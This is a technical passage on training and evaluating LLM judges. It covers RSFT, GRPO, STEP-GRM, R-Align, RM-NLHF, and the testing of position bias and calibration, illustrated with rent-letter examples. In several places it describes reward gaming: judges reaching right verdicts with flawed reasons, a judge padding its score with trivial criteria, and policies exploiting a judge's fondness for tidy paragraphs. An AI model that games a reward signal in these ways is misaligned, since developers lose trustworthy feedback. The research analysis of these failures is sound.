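In 2024, Wang and colleagues showed how to repeat the loop without any human preferences. They started with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and selected 20,582 WildChat prompts that another model, Mixtral, had classified as reasoning tasks. To get pairs of answers with a known winner, they had Mixtral answer each prompt and then write a closely related prompt that asked for something different. A good answer to the second prompt served as the worse answer to the first.

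For the rent letter, the modified prompt might ask for a letter offering the tenant a lower rent for signing a longer lease. The resulting letter could be polite and well organised, but it would not announce the increase. A judge has to compare the letter with the request to reject it, because the fault doesn't show in the quality of the writing. The team also tried asking directly for a bad answer, which led to a score of 80.7 on RewardBench after one round, compared with 83.8 for the modified prompts.

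In each round, a model wrote 15 judgments of every pair, and the team kept one correct judgment at random. They then balanced the data so that the first and second answers won equally often. Mixtral wrote the judgments in the first round, and the latest judge wrote them in later rounds. Each round of SFT started from the original Llama model. Every round used the same prompts, so continuing from the previous judge would have meant training repeatedly on much the same material. Later rounds still benefited from earlier training because the improved judge wrote their traces.

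The table shows the judge's results on RewardBench overall and on its Chat Hard subset, and its agreement with people on MT-Bench, excluding ties.

| Round | RewardBench (%) | Chat Hard (%) | Agreement with people on MT-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.4 | 58.9 | 77.8 |
| 1 | 83.9 | 69.0 | 79.0 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 75.4 | 78.7 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 78.9 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

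Two-thirds of the improvement on RewardBench came in the first round, which used traces written by another model. Training on the judge's own traces added 4.4 points over the next four rounds. On MT-Bench, the judge gained about one point in the first round and nothing afterwards. On human ratings from HelpSteer2, its score rose from 65.5% to 68.4% in the first round and reached 71.4% in the fourth.

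The difference may come from how the team made the worse answers. Their pairs train a judge to notice when an answer misses the request, a skill that the Chat Hard comparisons reward. They don't train it on the other criteria people use to choose between two answers that both address the request. The judge might reliably reject a letter about the wrong subject but be poor at choosing the better of two letters about the right one.

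Wang and colleagues also ran the loop on human preferences from HelpSteer2. After the first round, this judge scored 85.6% on RewardBench, ahead of the judge trained on artificial pairs. It reached only 87.0% by the third round and stayed there in the fourth, and by then the other judge had overtaken it. RewardBench may favour the kind of difference that the artificial pairs contain, so it is doubtful evidence of which judge is better.

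The subject of the training pairs also affected what the judge learned. In single rounds with other data, pairs about safety raised its score on the safety part of RewardBench from 69.2% to 87.0% but lowered its Chat Hard score from 58.9% to 55.4%. Pairs made from school maths problems raised the reasoning score by 4.5 points and left Chat Hard unchanged. Repeating the loop therefore doesn't remove the need for training pairs that resemble what the judge will later evaluate.

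All of these judges chose between two answers. Wang and colleagues left numerical scoring to future work, so their results do not show whether a ten-point scale would stay stable over repeated rounds. Scores might drift upwards from one round to the next, because a filter that checks only which answer won would not reject traces with inflated scores.

### The loop on 2.5 million examples

In 2025, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce applied the loop to a much larger dataset of 2.5 million examples. They built two judges, named FARE, with 8 and 20 billion parameters. The examples cover five tasks, including choosing between two answers, finding the faulty step in a solution and scoring a single answer. About 1.4 million came from existing datasets. The team made the rest by inserting errors into correct answers or by sampling up to 20 answers to a question and checking them against the known solution.

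The team divided the data into non-overlapping batches. For each example in a batch, the current judge wrote four judgments at a temperature of 0.9, and the team kept one correct judgment at random if there were any. An example with a 10% pass rate therefore has a 34% chance of entering the training set. Each round continued from the previous round's weights. This is safer than it would have been for Wang and colleagues, because each round used new examples.

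Each SFT batch began with the examples on which all four judgments had been correct and ended with those on which only one had been. This order barely changed how well the judge compared two answers, but it made the judge much better at finding faulty steps.

The larger judge started from gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and used no teacher. The smaller judge started from the base version of Qwen3-8B, because the team found that the finished version had already had too much training to be suitable. They first fine-tuned the base version on data from a larger teacher model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

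| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | Qwen3-8B | FARE-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 59.4 | 64.3 | 52.3 | 55.7 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 50.5 | 57.1 | 43.6 | 51.1 |
| PPE Correctness | 71.7 | 74.4 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| RM-Bench | 89.9 | 90.5 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| When2Call (use of tools) | 61.3 | 76.7 | 64.8 | 80.3 |
| ProcessBench (faulty steps) | 73.9 | 84.4 | 56.7 | 63.5 |

On JudgeBench, ReasoningJudgeBench and When2Call, a verdict counts as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders of the two answers, so random guessing would score 25%. The largest gains were in tool use and in finding faulty steps, where general-purpose models have probably had less training. On PPE Correctness and RM-Bench, FARE-8B did slightly worse than the ordinary Qwen3-8B, despite its extra training.

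Model size still matters a lot. Without further fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120B beat FARE-20B on four of the six benchmarks, including JudgeBench, where it scored 70.3. FARE-20B was ahead on tool use and, narrowly, on identifying faulty steps. A developer with enough computing power might do better to use the larger model, but a judge has to score many thousands of answers during reinforcement learning, and FARE-20B would need much less computing power to do so.

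These results are only indirect evidence about open-ended answers, because most of the benchmarks and much of the training data have answers that are objectively right or wrong. RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can ignore differences in style, is perhaps the closest to judging an open-ended answer such as a letter, and both judges changed least on it.

### Judges with fewer than two billion parameters

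A small model may fail as a judge because it can't identify a good answer or because it can't put its verdict into the required form. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide a way to distinguish these two causes in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They had Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters decide whether an answer met a single criterion, and compared the decisions with GPT-4o's.

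They obtained each decision in three ways. In the generative method, the model wrote a verdict, and unreadable verdicts counted as invalid. The second method compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The third used a probe, a linear classifier trained to predict GPT-4o's label from the model's internal activations, without changing the model.

The team then fine-tuned the models on GPT-4o's verdicts. Each training example contained a whole rubric and a list of Yes or No verdicts, with no reasoning. The team tested the models on PointRubric, which has general prompts with six criteria each, and RaR-Science-Static, which has science questions with 6 to 11 criteria each. Scores run from 0 to 1. The metric is weighted accuracy for PointRubric and macro-F1 for RaR-Science-Static. Macro-F1 gives Yes and No verdicts equal weight.

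| Model and method | PointRubric before SFT | PointRubric after SFT | Science before SFT | Science after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, written verdict | 0.518 | 0.902 | 0.443 | 0.708 |
| 1.7B, Yes/No probabilities | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.449 | 0.520 |
| 1.7B, probe | 0.875 | 0.845 | 0.835 | 0.828 |
| 8B, written verdict | 0.888 | 0.846 | 0.609 | 0.642 |
| 8B, probe | 0.914 | 0.912 | 0.864 | 0.861 |

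SFT greatly improved the written verdicts of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Before SFT, the probe scored 0.875 on PointRubric and 0.835 on the science questions, which suggests that the model already had much of the necessary information. After SFT, the probe scored slightly lower on both. The training therefore seems to have made the model better at writing down what it could already detect, with little sign that it could detect more.

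The 8-billion-parameter model had less to gain from fine-tuning, and its written verdicts became worse on PointRubric and only slightly better on the science questions. One possible reason is that the model was trained to judge a whole rubric at once but tested on one criterion at a time. Training on a different format could make a model worse at a test format it already handled well.

Unlike rejection-sampling fine-tuning, this experiment used examples that contained no reasoning and that the models did not write. GPT-4o also supplied the labels for the test, so a fine-tuned model could score well by learning GPT-4o's mistakes. Members of the team checked 600 of GPT-4o's decisions on PointRubric and agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by criterion. Most of the disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity.

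If the judge is small, a probe is worth trying before SFT. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on only 100 of the science questions reached 0.805 on them, while the model's written verdicts reached 0.708 after SFT. A judge that scores with a probe is no longer a generative reward model, because the score doesn't come from the text, and it gives no explanation that a person could check.

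### GRPO against rejection-sampling fine-tuning

DeepSeek-GRM's results suggest that fine-tuning on accepted traces and GRPO help about equally, but the two stages used different data and amounts of compute. Chaudhry compared the methods under closer control, though on counting problems that involve no judging. In a typical problem, the model must filter a range of whole numbers, for example by keeping only the primes, then change the remaining numbers in some way and give their count or sum. A program checks the answer.

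Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model wrote 192 solutions to each problem before training, and Chaudhry kept all the correct ones except exact duplicates. GRPO sampled new solutions at each of 300 steps. On the sets of 100 problems, each method sampled 19,200 solutions. Chaudhry tried nine settings for each version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning and one for GRPO, so careless tuning can't explain a poor result for rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

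| Training problems | Accuracy after rejection-sampling fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy ones | 65.9 | 74.3 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 |
| The 73 mixed ones that the model sometimes solved | 66.9 | 77.8 |

A single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning hardly changed the model's accuracy, which was 67.3% before training. GRPO led it by 8.4 to 10.9 points. Solutions that hit the length limit counted as wrong, and GRPO's solutions hit it more often. Even if every such solution from rejection-sampling fine-tuning had been correct, GRPO would still have led by at least 6 points.

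Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. The untrained model solved 29% of them, the models trained on accepted solutions solved 23% to 30%, and the models trained with GRPO solved 41% to 58%. The weighting derived earlier may partly explain this difference. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 in the mixed set but supplied only 595 of its 7,961 accepted solutions, or about 7%. Keeping one solution per problem would have raised that share to around 30%. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of solutions per problem might narrow the gap with GRPO, but did not test this.

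Dropping the problems that the model always or never solved did not help, but repeating the loop helped somewhat. Three rounds on the 73 selected problems, using solutions from the latest model in each round, reached 70.1%. This is 3.2 points above a single round and closes about 30% of the gap with GRPO. Chaudhry found that testing the same model on another machine could change its result by 2.3 points, which is close to this gain.

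Other researchers have found a smaller gap. Chaudhry cites two studies in which training on filtered samples did about as well as GRPO, and notes that both drew new samples from the current model at every iteration. So the gap may come largely from using old samples, and many short rounds might close more of it than three long ones.

Another reason for caution in applying these results to judges is that a judge can reason badly about two letters and still pick the labelled winner half the time. Bad reasoning about a counting problem rarely produces the right number, so nearly every accepted solution contains sound reasoning. On judging tasks, both methods would reinforce a good deal of poor reasoning, and GRPO would do so at every step. GRPO's advantage could therefore be smaller than on counting tasks, or at least harder to detect.

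### When to stop

One round of fine-tuning is likely to be enough when the judge's main weakness is the form of its output, such as unreadable scores or missing criteria. It is also a reasonable preparation for GRPO, as Liu and colleagues used it. One round may also be enough to adapt a capable judge to a narrow subject. Xu and colleagues gave FARE-20B one further round on 15,000 pairs of programming answers, and its accuracy at judging the quality of software tests rose by another 10.5 points.

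Further rounds make sense if the improved judge can produce accepted traces for lists it failed on before, or if the developer has new lists to add. When every round uses the same lists, it is safer to start each one from the original model, as Wang and colleagues did, but the judge can continue from its latest weights if the lists are new.

Agreement with people on held-out lists is a better guide to when to stop the rounds than the pass rate on the training lists, which SFT raises even if the judge only memorises their labels. By that measure, training of Wang and colleagues' judge could have stopped after one round for MT-Bench and after four for HelpSteer2, although its RewardBench score was still rising in the fifth.

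GRPO helps most when a judge is often, but not reliably, right about a list. In Chaudhry's experiment, the untrained model solved 98% of a sample of problems at least once in 64 attempts, and GRPO mainly turned these occasional successes into regular ones. The same measurement would be misleading for pairs of answers, because a judge that guessed at random would be right at least once in eight attempts more than 99% of the time. A developer could compare the judge's majority verdict over eight attempts with its single verdicts. If the majority is right clearly more often, the judge's errors are partly random, and GRPO has something to correct.

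For open-ended answers, the most encouraging GRPO result is still from Alibaba's story judge, which gained about five points at this stage. DeepSeek-GRM gained only 1.1 points.

GRPO also depends more on the labels. In one round of SFT, a wrong label does limited damage if the judge usually contradicts it, because few traces pass the filter. GRPO samples new verdicts on the same list as the judge changes and rewards the wrong verdict each time it appears, so that verdict becomes more common and is rewarded more often. Relabelling disputed lists is therefore at least as important before GRPO as before DPO.

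## Whether the reasoning supports the score

A consistency filter reads only the scores or the verdict at the end of a trace, so a trace can pass with bad reasons. Suppose a judge compares letter A with letter C, the warm one that leaves out the starting date, and the label records A as better. The judge writes three criteria, names the letter that each one favours, and picks a winner:

```
1. The letter should say when the new rent starts. :: tie
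2. The letter should be considerate. :: A
3. The letter should use short paragraphs. :: A
Better letter: A
```

The winner matches the label, so the filter keeps the trace. But the judge failed to flag the missing date, credited A with C's warmth, and relied on paragraph length. SFT would train the next judge to repeat these errors. That judge might score a tidy letter without a date above a plain one that has it, and a policy trained on its scores would learn to write tidy letters.

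Judges often reach the correct verdict through flawed reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared models' critiques with comments that people had written on the same pairs of answers. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter judge's. On maths problems, by contrast, invalid reasoning rarely led to the right answer.

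### Measuring the reasoning separately

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, introduce STEP-GRM, a method for training judges that write traces in roughly the format above. They measure three things:

- Outcome accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same winner as people did.
- Process consistency is how closely the judge's criteria match the points that people raised.
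- Local accuracy is the share of correct verdicts among the criteria that match a human point.

Suppose people commented that A gives the starting date, that C is warmer, and that A invites the tenant to call. The trace above has the right winner, so it counts as correct for outcome accuracy. Its criteria cover two of these three points, for a process consistency of about 67%. Its verdicts on both of those points are wrong, so its local accuracy is zero.

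The human points came from the annotators' comments in HelpSteer3. Qwen3.5-Plus turned these comments into structured reference evaluations and then scored the judges against them. If a reference evaluation misstated or omitted a comment, that error would affect the scores.

### How STEP-GRM supervises the criteria and verdicts

The teacher, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, wrote a structured evaluation of each preference pair from four public datasets, and Chen and colleagues kept only the evaluations whose winner matched the label. They give about 109,000 as both the number of pairs collected and the number left after filtering, so the teacher's pass rate is unclear. They trained the judge, a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 of the evaluations using supervised fine-tuning. For GRPO, they drew 5,000 pairs from those that the judge got right in two to six of eight attempts.

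During GRPO, a second model called the probe checks the verdict on each criterion:

1. The team splits teacher traces into single criteria, each with its verdict, and trains a 4-billion-parameter model on 10,000 of these examples.
2. The team freezes this model, so it can't adapt to the judge's habits.
3. For each criterion that the judge writes, the probe reads the request, the two answers and that criterion alone. It doesn't see the other criteria or any of the judge's verdicts.
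4. The probe picks one answer or declares a tie, and the judge earns the share of its verdicts that agree with the probe's.

The full reward is

$$R = R_{\text{out}} + R_{\text{crit}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{fmt}},$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for the right winner, $R_{\text{crit}}$ is the agreement with the probe, and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ rewards correct format. If the probe judged the three rent-letter criteria correctly, it would disagree with every verdict in the trace above, which would earn 1.2. A trace with the same criteria, correct verdicts and the right winner would earn 2.2. With the outcome reward alone, the two would earn the same.

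A trace with three correct verdicts and the wrong winner would also earn 1.2, the same reward as a lucky guess. A judge could also raise its agreement with the probe by writing trivial criteria on which the letters obviously tie, such as being written in English.

The other form of supervision discourages trivial criteria by using a reference rubric that the judge sees only in training. The judge first writes a trace $c$ from the ordinary prompt $x$. The same model then reads the prompt with the reference rubric added, $x^+$, and computes how probable each token of that trace would have been. The difference and the resulting weight are

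$$\Delta_t = \log P_\theta(c_t\mid x^+, c_{<t}) - \log P_\theta(c_t\mid x, c_{<t}), \qquad g_t = \sigma(5\Delta_t).$$

If the rubric raises the probability of the word "date" from 0.2 to 0.4, the word's weight is 0.97. If the rubric lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the weight is 0.03. If the rubric makes no difference, the weight is 0.5. Training then makes each token more probable under the ordinary prompt, in proportion to its weight. The judge therefore learns to favour words that the rubric supports and needs no rubric after training.

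The weights seem essential. If every token had the same weight, the updates would roughly cancel, because each token would be reinforced only as often as the judge already writes it. Without the weighting, the 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 79.0 on RewardBench and RM-Bench, compared with 78.9 without any rubric guidance and 79.7 with the full method.

The prompt with the reference rubric also shows which answer each criterion favours, so the guidance can include verdicts as well as criteria, much like the hints that DeepSeek-GRM's teacher received.

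### Better verdicts with worse reasons

The table shows Chen and colleagues' results on HelpSteer3.

| Training | Outcome accuracy (%) | Process consistency (%) | Local accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| SFT, then GRPO on outcomes alone | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| STEP-GRM without the probe's reward | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| STEP-GRM without rubric guidance | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
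| Full STEP-GRM | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Training with GRPO on outcomes alone made the judge better at picking the winner but worse at explaining why. It rewards every trace that picks the right winner, so the judge gets no extra reward for checking for a starting date if a quick impression leads to the same choice. The full method improved all three measures. Removing the probe's reward hurt local accuracy most, and removing the rubric guidance hurt process consistency most, so each seems to do mainly what the team designed it for.

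The reasoning is still weak after full training. By a rough estimate, full STEP-GRM covers and correctly judges 23% of the points that human evaluators make, compared with 18% after SFT and 15% after GRPO on outcomes alone. These figures are process consistency multiplied by local accuracy, and they assume that process consistency is roughly the share of human points that a judge covers.

STEP-GRM's measures follow a protocol from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which found the same decline on a test that depends less on models. In that test, people compared pieces of creative writing and wrote their reasons as separate points. A judge recovered 23.9% of these points before training and 16.8% after GRPO on outcomes alone. With a reward for both picking the right winner and giving reasons that matched people's, it recovered 25.3%. On HelpSteer3 comments that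 GPT-5 had split into points, the same reward raised the figure from 25.1% to 37.2%. The judge had trained on HelpSteer3 data prepared in the same way, so much of that gain may not carry over to other kinds of writing. The evidence that outcome-only training harms the reasoning is therefore stronger than the evidence that the new reward improves it beyond its level before training.

Wang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 label faults in the judges' reasons. The share of reasons in which a judge praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under outcome-only training. With the combined reward, it fell to almost zero.

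### Other ways to check the reasons

The cheapest remedy needs no reference at all. In *ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter judge writes several traces for each pair. For each one that passes the consistency filter, the team calculates

$$R^* = \bar p_{\text{reasoning}} \times \bar p_{\text{answer}},$$

where the two terms are the average probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its reasoning and of its final answer. The trace with the highest $R^*$ goes into SFT. A trace with averages of 0.85 and 0.98 scores 0.83 and would beat one with 0.80 and 0.99, which scores 0.79.

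This rule needs almost no extra computation once the traces exist, because the model computes the probabilities as it writes. However, it measures only the model's confidence. A stock phrase such as "well organised and clear" is easy to predict, while a remark about the missing date may be less so, and the rule could therefore select the less informative trace. The judge scored 92.1% on RewardBench after this stage, compared with 92.0% for the earlier version that wrote the traces. Those scores reflect whole training stages, so they don't show whether $R^*$ chose better traces than random selection would have.

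Human comments provide a more meaningful check of a judge's reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* introduces RM-NLHF, in which GPT-5-mini extracts the main points from a person's comments and from the judge's critique. A judge that picks the right winner earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the two sets of points are similar enough. Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model could check critiques without the human comments, using 49 critiques they had labelled themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed 73% of the critiques correctly without the comments and 92% when it compared main points with them. GPT-5-mini assessed 49% correctly without the comments and 86% with them.

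Few datasets contain such comments, so the team trained a scalar model to predict the reward for pairs without them and kept updating it as the judge changed. Giving the bonus only to pairs with comments worked worse than giving it to none, perhaps because the judge was then rewarded for different behaviour on the two kinds of pair. The full procedure made each training step 26% longer for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter one. Collecting the comments takes further work.

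*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the human comments with explanations by Gemini-3-Pro, which sees each pair with its label and describes why the preferred answer is better. For HelpSteer3, Gemini instead combines several people's comments. During training, GPT-OSS-120B identifies the deciding factor in this reference explanation and checks whether the judge mentioned it. The judge earns 1 if it names the factor and picks the right winner, and 0 otherwise. The trace at the start of this section would earn 0 because it leaves out the fact that C lacks a date.

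Writing the references takes one call to a strong model per pair, and checking the traces sampled in training takes calls to a large model. The method also treats one explanation as the right one. Someone could reasonably prefer A because it invites the tenant to call, but a judge that gave this reason would fail the check if Gemini's reference had named the date instead. If a label is wrong, the reference will be an argument for the worse answer, as with hinted traces.

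Lai and colleagues also use Gemini-3-Pro to measure spurious correctness, the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose reasons don't match the reference. On HelpSteer3, this share was 5.6% for Gemini-3-Pro itself, the lowest of all the models tested, 11.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning, and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Some of Gemini's advantage probably comes from agreeing with its own explanations. The team's annotators largely agreed with Gemini about whether the reasons matched in 53 cases (an F1 score of 0.90), but they used the same references.

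*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to stop a teacher from inventing criteria to defend a choice it has already made. The teacher first lists the differences between two answers, with quotations, and marks each difference as material or immaterial. It then writes the criteria from the request and this list, without seeing the full answers. Next it judges both answers on each criterion, and then it picks a winner. The teacher never sees the label, which is used only to filter the results. This doesn't fully separate the criteria from the choice, because the quotations and the marks could still reveal which answer the teacher favours.

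The judge learns to write all four parts in one trace. During GRPO, another model compares the judge's claims with the $K$ points in the teacher's reference. The reward is the matching score divided by $K$, or zero if the judge picks the wrong winner. Only the judge's first $K$ claims count; without this limit, it listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3. Each claim can match only one point, so a vague claim such as "A is more useful" can't earn credit for several.

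Chen and colleagues also tested a version that added the two rewards instead of multiplying them, so a judge could be rewarded for plausible reasons even when it picked the wrong winner. Spurious correctness was 10.2% with this version, compared with 5.1% for the full method. RM-NLHF also did worse when it rewarded good critiques with wrong verdicts. STEP-GRM also adds its rewards. Multiplying them might improve it, but its developers don't report trying this.

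On a test built from HelpSteer3, GRPO on outcomes alone raised RightDiff's accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1% but lowered the share of reference points it recovered from 68.3% to 54.1%. The full method reached 77.7% accuracy and recovered 79.6% of the reference points. These results support STEP-GRM's but are not independent evidence, because the two projects share a lead author and use the same four datasets. Qwen3.7-Max wrote the reference points, so the test measures agreement with a model's account of what mattered to people.

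### Effects on accuracy

Most of these projects also trained an otherwise similar judge on outcomes alone. The table shows average accuracy on each project's benchmarks. Because the benchmarks differ, figures can be compared only within a row.

| Method and size of judge | Trained on outcomes alone (%) | Trained on outcomes and reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| STEP-GRM, 4B | 78.3 | 79.7 |
| RightDiff, 8B | 78.6 | 81.1 |
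| R-Align, 8B | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| R-Align, 14B | 76.4 | 78.0 |
| RM-NLHF, 7B | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| Wang and colleagues' combined reward, 14B | 76.8 | 82.9 |
| Wang and colleagues' combined reward, 30B | 80.3 | 84.6 |

The paper on RM-NLHF prints an average of 64.8% for the full method, but its seven benchmark scores average 63.4%.

Checking the reasons helped in every row, usually by one to three points. The combined reward produced the biggest gains, mostly on JudgeBench, where the 14-billion-parameter judge rose from 70.0% to 79.1%. That benchmark tests knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, where a careful check can find a definite error.

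The gains are much smaller on tests of taste. On PPE Preference, the R-Align judges scored 63.6% and 65.7%, compared with 63.7% and 65.7% for the judges trained on outcomes alone. RM-NLHF gained only 0.4 points on LitBench, a test of creative writing. Better reasons may not improve accuracy much on these tests because people often disagree about which answer is better.

In all of these comparisons, the judge trained on reasons also received more information. An R-Align judge learns from Gemini-3-Pro's explanations, while the judge it is compared with learns only from the labels. Some of the gain could come from this extra information, whether or not the judge's verdicts depend on the reasons it writes.

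### Effects on a policy

Lai and colleagues used two existing models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, as judges to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The two had nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%), but 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Rewards rose steadily under both judges, but the policy's average benchmark score improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

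Two models can differ in many ways besides their reasoning, so the team's comparison of its own judges is more informative. Policies trained with the R-Align judges averaged 59.7 (8B judge) and 61.7 (14B), compared with 57.6 and 59.4 for policies whose judges were trained on outcomes alone. When the judge was Qwen3-8B without judge training, the policy averaged 58.1, so outcome-only training had made the 8B judge slightly less useful for training policies. With the 8B judge, R-Align raised the policy's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 53.1 to 59.5, but lowered it on IFBench, which tests whether models follow exact instructions, from 30.3 to 26.9.

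Lai and colleagues report that, across the judges they tested, ordinary accuracy correlated only weakly with how well the policy did (0.22 to 0.38), while the share of verdicts with both the right winner and matching reasons correlated strongly (0.92 to 0.96). Much of this contrast depends on one judge, RRM-32B. The published scores of the other six give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. The stricter measure still does better, but this comparison covers only six judges from two base models.

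Other comparisons also favour checking the reasons. With Wang and colleagues' combined reward, a policy scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, compared with 62.0% under the outcome-only judge. On the benchmark's harder general prompts, it scored 21.2%, compared with 19.1%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. A policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52% and lost 39% of comparisons against one trained with the outcome-only judge, while writing shorter answers. Its lead ranged from about 5 to 23 points across the four models that judged the comparisons.

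STEP-GRM and RightDiff provide weaker evidence of this kind. Their 8-billion-parameter versions labelled preference pairs for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO, and the resulting policies averaged 48.8 (STEP-GRM) and 48.7 (RightDiff) across Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The best policies trained with other reward models averaged 47.1. Neither comparison includes a version of the same judge trained on outcomes alone, so the gain could come from the base model, the teacher or the data.

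For open-ended writing, the benefit may therefore be larger in policy training than in accuracy tests. A benchmark uses a fixed set of letters, in which paragraph length may happen to correlate with quality. During training, a policy can change paragraph length without improving anything else, and a judge that relies on paragraph length will keep rewarding the change.

### Explanations for a reader

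A developer might also want good reasons so that a person can check the judge's work. The closest evidence comes from a test with a model as the reader. Wang and colleagues had RM-NLHF select two answers to each prompt, then had both RM-NLHF and the outcome-only judge critique them. Gemini 2.5 Pro used only these critiques to write an improved answer. On HumanEval+, a programming test, the improved answer was correct 87.2% of the time with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with the other judge's. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 7.0% and 6.6%.

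This shows that the critiques contained more usable advice about code, but there is little sign that they did for general requests. A person reading the critiques has a different task, because they need to notice when the judge is wrong. They can check a specific claim in seconds, for example that letter C has no starting date, but a claim that A is "more professional" is hard to dispute. Specific reasons could also make a wrong verdict more convincing, so only a test with human readers could settle whether they help.

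Reasons that match people's may still not affect the judge's decision. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, their judge began to make decisions that contradicted them. Rewarding both the reasons and the decision makes them agree more often, but a judge could achieve this by choosing a winner first and then recalling the points people usually make. A direct test would be to change one verdict in a finished trace, such as the one on the starting date, and see whether the judge then picks a different letter.

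## Testing the trained judge

A judge may do well on its training lists because it has memorised them, so its developer sets some labelled lists aside before training and makes sure that no prompt appears in both sets. A sensible test plan measures six things in this order:

1. accuracy on the held-out lists
2. agreement when the answers change places
3. agreement between repeated runs on the same input
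4. the share of ties
5. the spread and calibration of the scores
6. accuracy on kinds of task absent from training

### The measures on the rent letters

Accuracy is the share of lists in which the best answer gets the highest score, or the share of pairs that the judge puts in the labelled order. With accuracy $p$ on $N$ independent lists, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At 80% accuracy, that is 4 percentage points with 100 lists and 1 point with 1,600, so on a small test a two-point lead over another judge is weak evidence that the judge is better.

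To check the effect of order, suppose a judge scores the rent letters once from A to D and once in reverse.

| Order in the prompt | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| D, C, B, A | 7 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

People ranked the letters A, B, C, D from best to worst. In the first presentation order, the judge gets all six pairs right. In the second, it ties A with C and puts C above B, so it gets four right. Its average accuracy is 10 out of 12, or 83%, but only four of the six pairs (67%) are right in both orders. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls this stricter measure consistent accuracy. A judge that always preferred the first of two answers would have an ordinary accuracy of 50% and a consistent accuracy of zero.

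The two measures together show how much of a judge's accuracy comes from order. Let $c$ be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and $s$ the share on which it picks the right answer in both. If there are no ties, each inconsistent pair is right exactly once, so average accuracy is

$$s + \frac{1-c}{2}.$$

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang et al., 2026) reports $c = 79.4\%$ and $s = 54.7\%$ on JudgeBench for Skywork-Critic-70B, a fine-tuned judge. The formula gives an accuracy of 65.0%, close to the measured 65.8%. About ten points of that accuracy come from pairs on which the judge picked a different answer when the order was swapped.

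Some of those changes may be random. Running each prompt twice with the answers in the same order shows how many. If 10% of verdicts change between identical runs and 25% change after a swap, order probably accounts for most of the 15-point difference.

The treatment of ties can change a judge's measured accuracy considerably. Suppose a judge ties on 20% of pairs and is right on 80% of the rest. Its accuracy is 64% if ties count as errors, 74% if each counts as half correct, and 80% if the developer leaves them out. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for long texts, counts ties as errors, and generative models did much worse on it when they scored answers than when they picked the best one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores models gave to individual answers with the same models' pairwise verdicts. GPT-5-Chat's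 scores and verdicts agreed 78% of the time when models of very different strength had written the answers, but only 42% when one model had written them all.

The standard deviation within a list measures how far apart the scores are. It is 2.3 for scores of 8, 7, 5 and 2, but 0.4 for 9, 9, 9 and 8. GRPO divides by this number, so it treats 9, 9, 9 and 8 the same as 10, 10, 10 and 1, and a one-point scoring error can count as much as a serious fault. Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of four answers from a policy in training. Their 8-billion-parameter probe was very accurate on a fixed test set but gave nearly the same reward to every answer in a group. Their 1.7-billion-parameter probe was slightly less accurate on the test set but separated the policy's answers better. Developers should therefore measure spread on answers from the policy that the judge will score.

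A judge is well calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence suggests. With eight runs per pair, the share of runs that agree can serve as the confidence. If six runs prefer the same answer, that answer should be better about 75% of the time. The developer can also compare the judge's scores with human ratings. In the first run above, the average score is 5.5 and the average rating is 5.25. A constant difference like this is harmless in GRPO, but it matters if the developer uses a fixed cut-off.

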